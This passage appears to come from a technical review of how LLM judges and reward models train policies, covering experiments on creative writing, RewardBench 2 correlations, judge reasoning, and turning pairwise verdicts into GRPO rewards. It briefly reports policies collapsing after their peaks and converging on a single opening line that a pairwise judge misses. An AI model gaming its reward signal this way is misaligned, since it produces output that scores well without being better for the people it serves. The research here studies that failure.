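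The loss is $-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\Delta$ in place of the difference between two scores. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the frozen copy.

At the start, the policy and the copy are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and a wrong verdict pushes the policy as hard as a right one, but in the opposite direction. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and its errors are random, its average push is $2a-1$ times that of a perfect judge, so a more accurate judge would always train the policy better. A judge with 79.2% accuracy would give 58% of the full push, and one with 82.3% would give 65%.

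Real errors are systematic, so two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions if they err on different kinds of answers. A judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from. Raychev and colleagues had each judge compare every pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't measure either effect.

### Creative-writing judges put to work

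The experiment began with 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to predict these labels, and the resulting reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the new labels. They trained answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning and thinking judges with GRPO. At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did.

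The researchers then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, saved the policies' stories every ten steps, and had the reference judge compare the stories. The table shows the Elo lead of the policy trained with the answer-only judge over the one trained with the thinking judge. A negative number means the policy trained with the thinking judge was better.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at the peak (95% interval) | Lead averaged over the five best snapshots |
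|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 |

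The less accurate judge trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight settings. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Policies trained by thinking judges also fell an average of 130 points after their peaks, compared with 60 for the other policies.

The intervals exclude zero in five settings, but they account only for the sampling of comparisons, not variation between training runs, and each setting had one run per judge. Four of the eight settings also share the same two 4-billion-parameter judges, so a single unlucky run of the thinking judge could have affected all four. Individual snapshots are also noisy. In a related comparison, one policy's rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps, so the average of five snapshots is more trustworthy than the peak.

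Training the judge for longer did not always produce a better policy either. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge every 50 steps and trained policies with the saved versions. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the 250-step judge trained the better policy. If the judges' errors had been random, the 300-step judge would have given an 11% stronger training signal. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result because the policy runs were shorter and the paper shows the results only as smoothed curves.

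The policy still peaked higher with a trained judge than with an untrained one. With 4-billion-parameter answer-only judges, it peaked at 961 when the judge was trained and 476 when it was not. With thinking judges, the peaks were 803 and 542. By step 460, however, the policy trained with the trained thinking judge had dropped to 501, below the 542 peak reached with the untrained one.

Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average rating of the five best snapshots was 1,467 with the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 1,513 with the 8-billion one and 1,630 with the 14-billion one. These ratings come from a different set of comparisons than the peaks in the previous paragraph. Among thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one, at 1,488 to 1,437. In a line fitted to all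 16 runs, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges, while doubling the policy's size adds 176 and 119 respectively.

Letting the policy move further from the frozen copy also helped. With an answer-only judge, the policy's peak rose from about 380 at $\beta=0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta=0.002$, the smallest value tested.

### How much depends on the reference judge

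All these ratings come from one reference judge, which resembles the judges that won. It is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, as the smaller answer-only judges were. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models on stories unlike those in the training data. The reference judge and the answer-only judges would then agree for reasons unrelated to good writing.

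A second judge, Qwen3-235B, also compared the peak stories from two settings, with 40 prompts from each. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The Elo leads in the table imply about 60 wins out of 80, but the 95% interval around the second judge's result reaches only to 50. The second judge's results therefore show a much smaller advantage than the reference judge's, if any. The second judge used a different rubric and is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so its results don't show which ranking human readers would share.

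High ratings also may not have meant good writing. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time cannot detect this pattern.

The experiment can't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training a policy, because the training method changed along with the output format. An answer-only judge trained by reinforcement learning would help separate the two effects. Raychev and colleagues present the result as a comparison of two practical recipes in one domain. They suspect that, because the reward depended only on the letter, the thinking judges learned reasoning that supports the right letter on familiar stories but fails on new ones.

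### Benchmark scores, best-of-N and policy training

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's performance in both uses. For best-of-N selection, Tulu 3 8B after SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. This is a favorable case for a benchmark, because the answers come from a policy that never changes. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got too many of their 16 answers right for the selection to matter much.

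The policy experiments used 17 scalar reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. In the table, "matched" reward models are those that started from a Tulu checkpoint and were trained on preference data that included the PPO prompts.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
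| Trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Started from Llama-Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Started from Tulu, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the matched models, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three models built on Llama-Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers from sets of 16, yet they barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch comes only from their later training. Repeating these runs with a weaker KL penalty produced the same gap.

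Across all 17 reward models, benchmark score and policy score have a correlation of 0.72, but that figure depends on the three models with reversed labels. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, while the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 quality is still 0.66. A benchmark can rule out a terrible reward model, but among decent ones it can't replace a test with the policy a developer plans to train. Malik and colleagues advise using the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model with one's own starting model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

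Judges that write out their reasoning show the same problem. Lai and colleagues compared untrained Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* that was trained by reinforcement learning. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference. Reward rose steadily when either judge was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

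Lai and colleagues then correlated each measure with the quality of the trained policy. The correlation for verdict accuracy was 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE Preference. For the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasons, it was 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. These correlations seem to cover only seven judges. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9, and a measured 0.95 with a true value from about 0.7 to 0.99. The judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 also differed by less than four points, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with policy quality.

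### Judges that did train better policies

In other experiments, a better judge trained a better policy, and in the clearest of them the judge gave better reasons. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared each policy answer with one that another model had written in advance. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, and an answer much longer than the prepared one counted as a loss. The table groups their eight policy tests into three on chat and five on math, science, programming and precise instructions.

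| Judge used in training | Five tests of checkable tasks | Three chat tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
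| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Even an untrained judge produced most of the improvement in the policy. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it scored half a point lower overall than the policy trained with the untrained judge. It scored higher on chat but lower on checkable tasks. R-Align, which also requires sound reasons, beat verdict-only training by 2.1 and 2.3 points. Each result comes from a single reported run, so the half-point differences between untrained and verdict-only judges may be due to chance.

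Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Team compared two versions of their 30-billion-parameter judge, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for both its reasons and its verdicts. They used each to train a policy, starting from a pretrained Qwen model of the same size after light supervised fine-tuning. On Arena Hard v2, a chat test graded by a language model, the policy's score on hard prompts rose from 12.6% to 19.1% with the verdict-only judge and to 21.2% with the other. On creative writing, it rose from 41.1% to 62.0% and 69.1%, respectively. The error ranges overlap for hard prompts, so only the seven-point advantage in creative writing is convincing. The judge that produced the better policy was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of sound reasons. The experiment also didn't include an untrained judge for comparison.

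*RLLM*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, tests judge training more directly, using mathematics. It trained Qwen3-32B as a judge with the J1 method, then used that judge to train a Qwen3-1.7B policy. The policy first wrote solutions to difficult problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. The judge learned to reproduce those marks from about 18,800 examples, assessing one solution at a time. It then supplied the reward while the policy trained on 3,000 problems without reference answers. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

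| Reward model | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B, scalar | 36.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, scalar | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the policy's solutions | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama's solutions | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4% |
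| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4% |

The Skywork model led RewardBench 2, yet it was less useful here than an untrained judge the same size as the policy (1.7 billion parameters). This may be partly because the Skywork model comes from the Llama family and the policy from Qwen. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge also did poorly, at 35.7%. But GPT-OSS-120B, from a third family, reached 41.3%, so a judge from a different family than the policy can still be useful.

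Training the large judge on the policy's own solutions raised its accuracy on held-out solutions from 70.3% to 81.1%. The policy trained with this judge was 1.5 points more accurate than the one trained with the untrained judge. Most of that lead comes from one competition, HMMT 2024, where the difference was 6.6 points, or about two problems out of thirty. Without that competition, the lead is 0.3 points. Judges trained on other models' solutions also became more accurate on solutions of the same kind, but the policies trained with them were worse than the one trained with the untrained judge. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that the reward model's training data should match the policy.

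Reinforcement learning on the policy's solutions barely changed Qwen3-1.7B's judging accuracy, from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy did not benefit. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the policy. They did not train judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters in this comparison, so it doesn't show how large a judge must be before training it helps.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

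A pairwise judge outputs a choice between two answers, but GRPO needs a number for each of the policy's answers. How the choices are converted into numbers can matter as much as the judge. *RRC* (August 2026) kept the judge fixed and changed only how its verdicts became rewards.

The usual method compares each answer with one reference answer and uses the judge's probability for the winning letter as the reward. This works badly when the judge reasons first, because its probabilities after reasoning are nearly 0 or 1. In an invented example where four answers get probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.001, GRPO gives advantages of about +0.58 to each of the first three and −1.73 to the last. The policy therefore learns almost nothing about which of the three good answers is best.

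Ranking-based rewards use only the verdicts. The judge compares the policy's answers with one another, and each answer's reward is its number of wins:

$$r(x,o_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ o_j]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ o_j]$ is 1 if answer $i$ beats answer $j$ and 0 otherwise. With four answers and a consistent judge, the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The factor $\alpha$ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the researchers have the judge vote several times and look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

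A second version compares each answer with a set of "anchor" answers that a frozen model generates in advance, and counts the wins. The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering. The judges learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3-billion reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8-billion | WildBench, 3-billion | WildBench, 8-billion |
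|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Scalar model's score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Judge's probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Wins among the answers | 36.4 | 38.7 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |

Counting wins raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.0 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 2.9 with the 8-billion one. Neither gain comes from a better-trained judge, because each judge's weights stayed the same. The smaller judge with rankings did slightly better than the larger one with probabilities. Taking a majority vote over eight verdicts added at most 1.9 points. The paper's headline gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 35.8% to 41.3%, comes from using anchors and voting together.

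Whitehouse and colleagues found a similar effect with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge. The policy won 46.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when the judge scored one answer at a time, and 49.2% when the judge compared all pairs of answers and the researchers averaged the scores. With the Skywork model in place of the judge, the policy won 47.2%.

A consistent ranking of eight answers always gives rewards from 0 to 7, however much the answers differ. The number of wins therefore doesn't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although the *RRC* paper argues that it does. If the answers are practically equal, the policy learns from noise. Anchors avoid this because similar answers can tie. But once the policy beats every anchor every time, all its answers get the same reward and the training signal disappears.

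Anchors also don't necessarily save judgments. Comparing all pairs among eight answers takes 28 judgments, and comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64.
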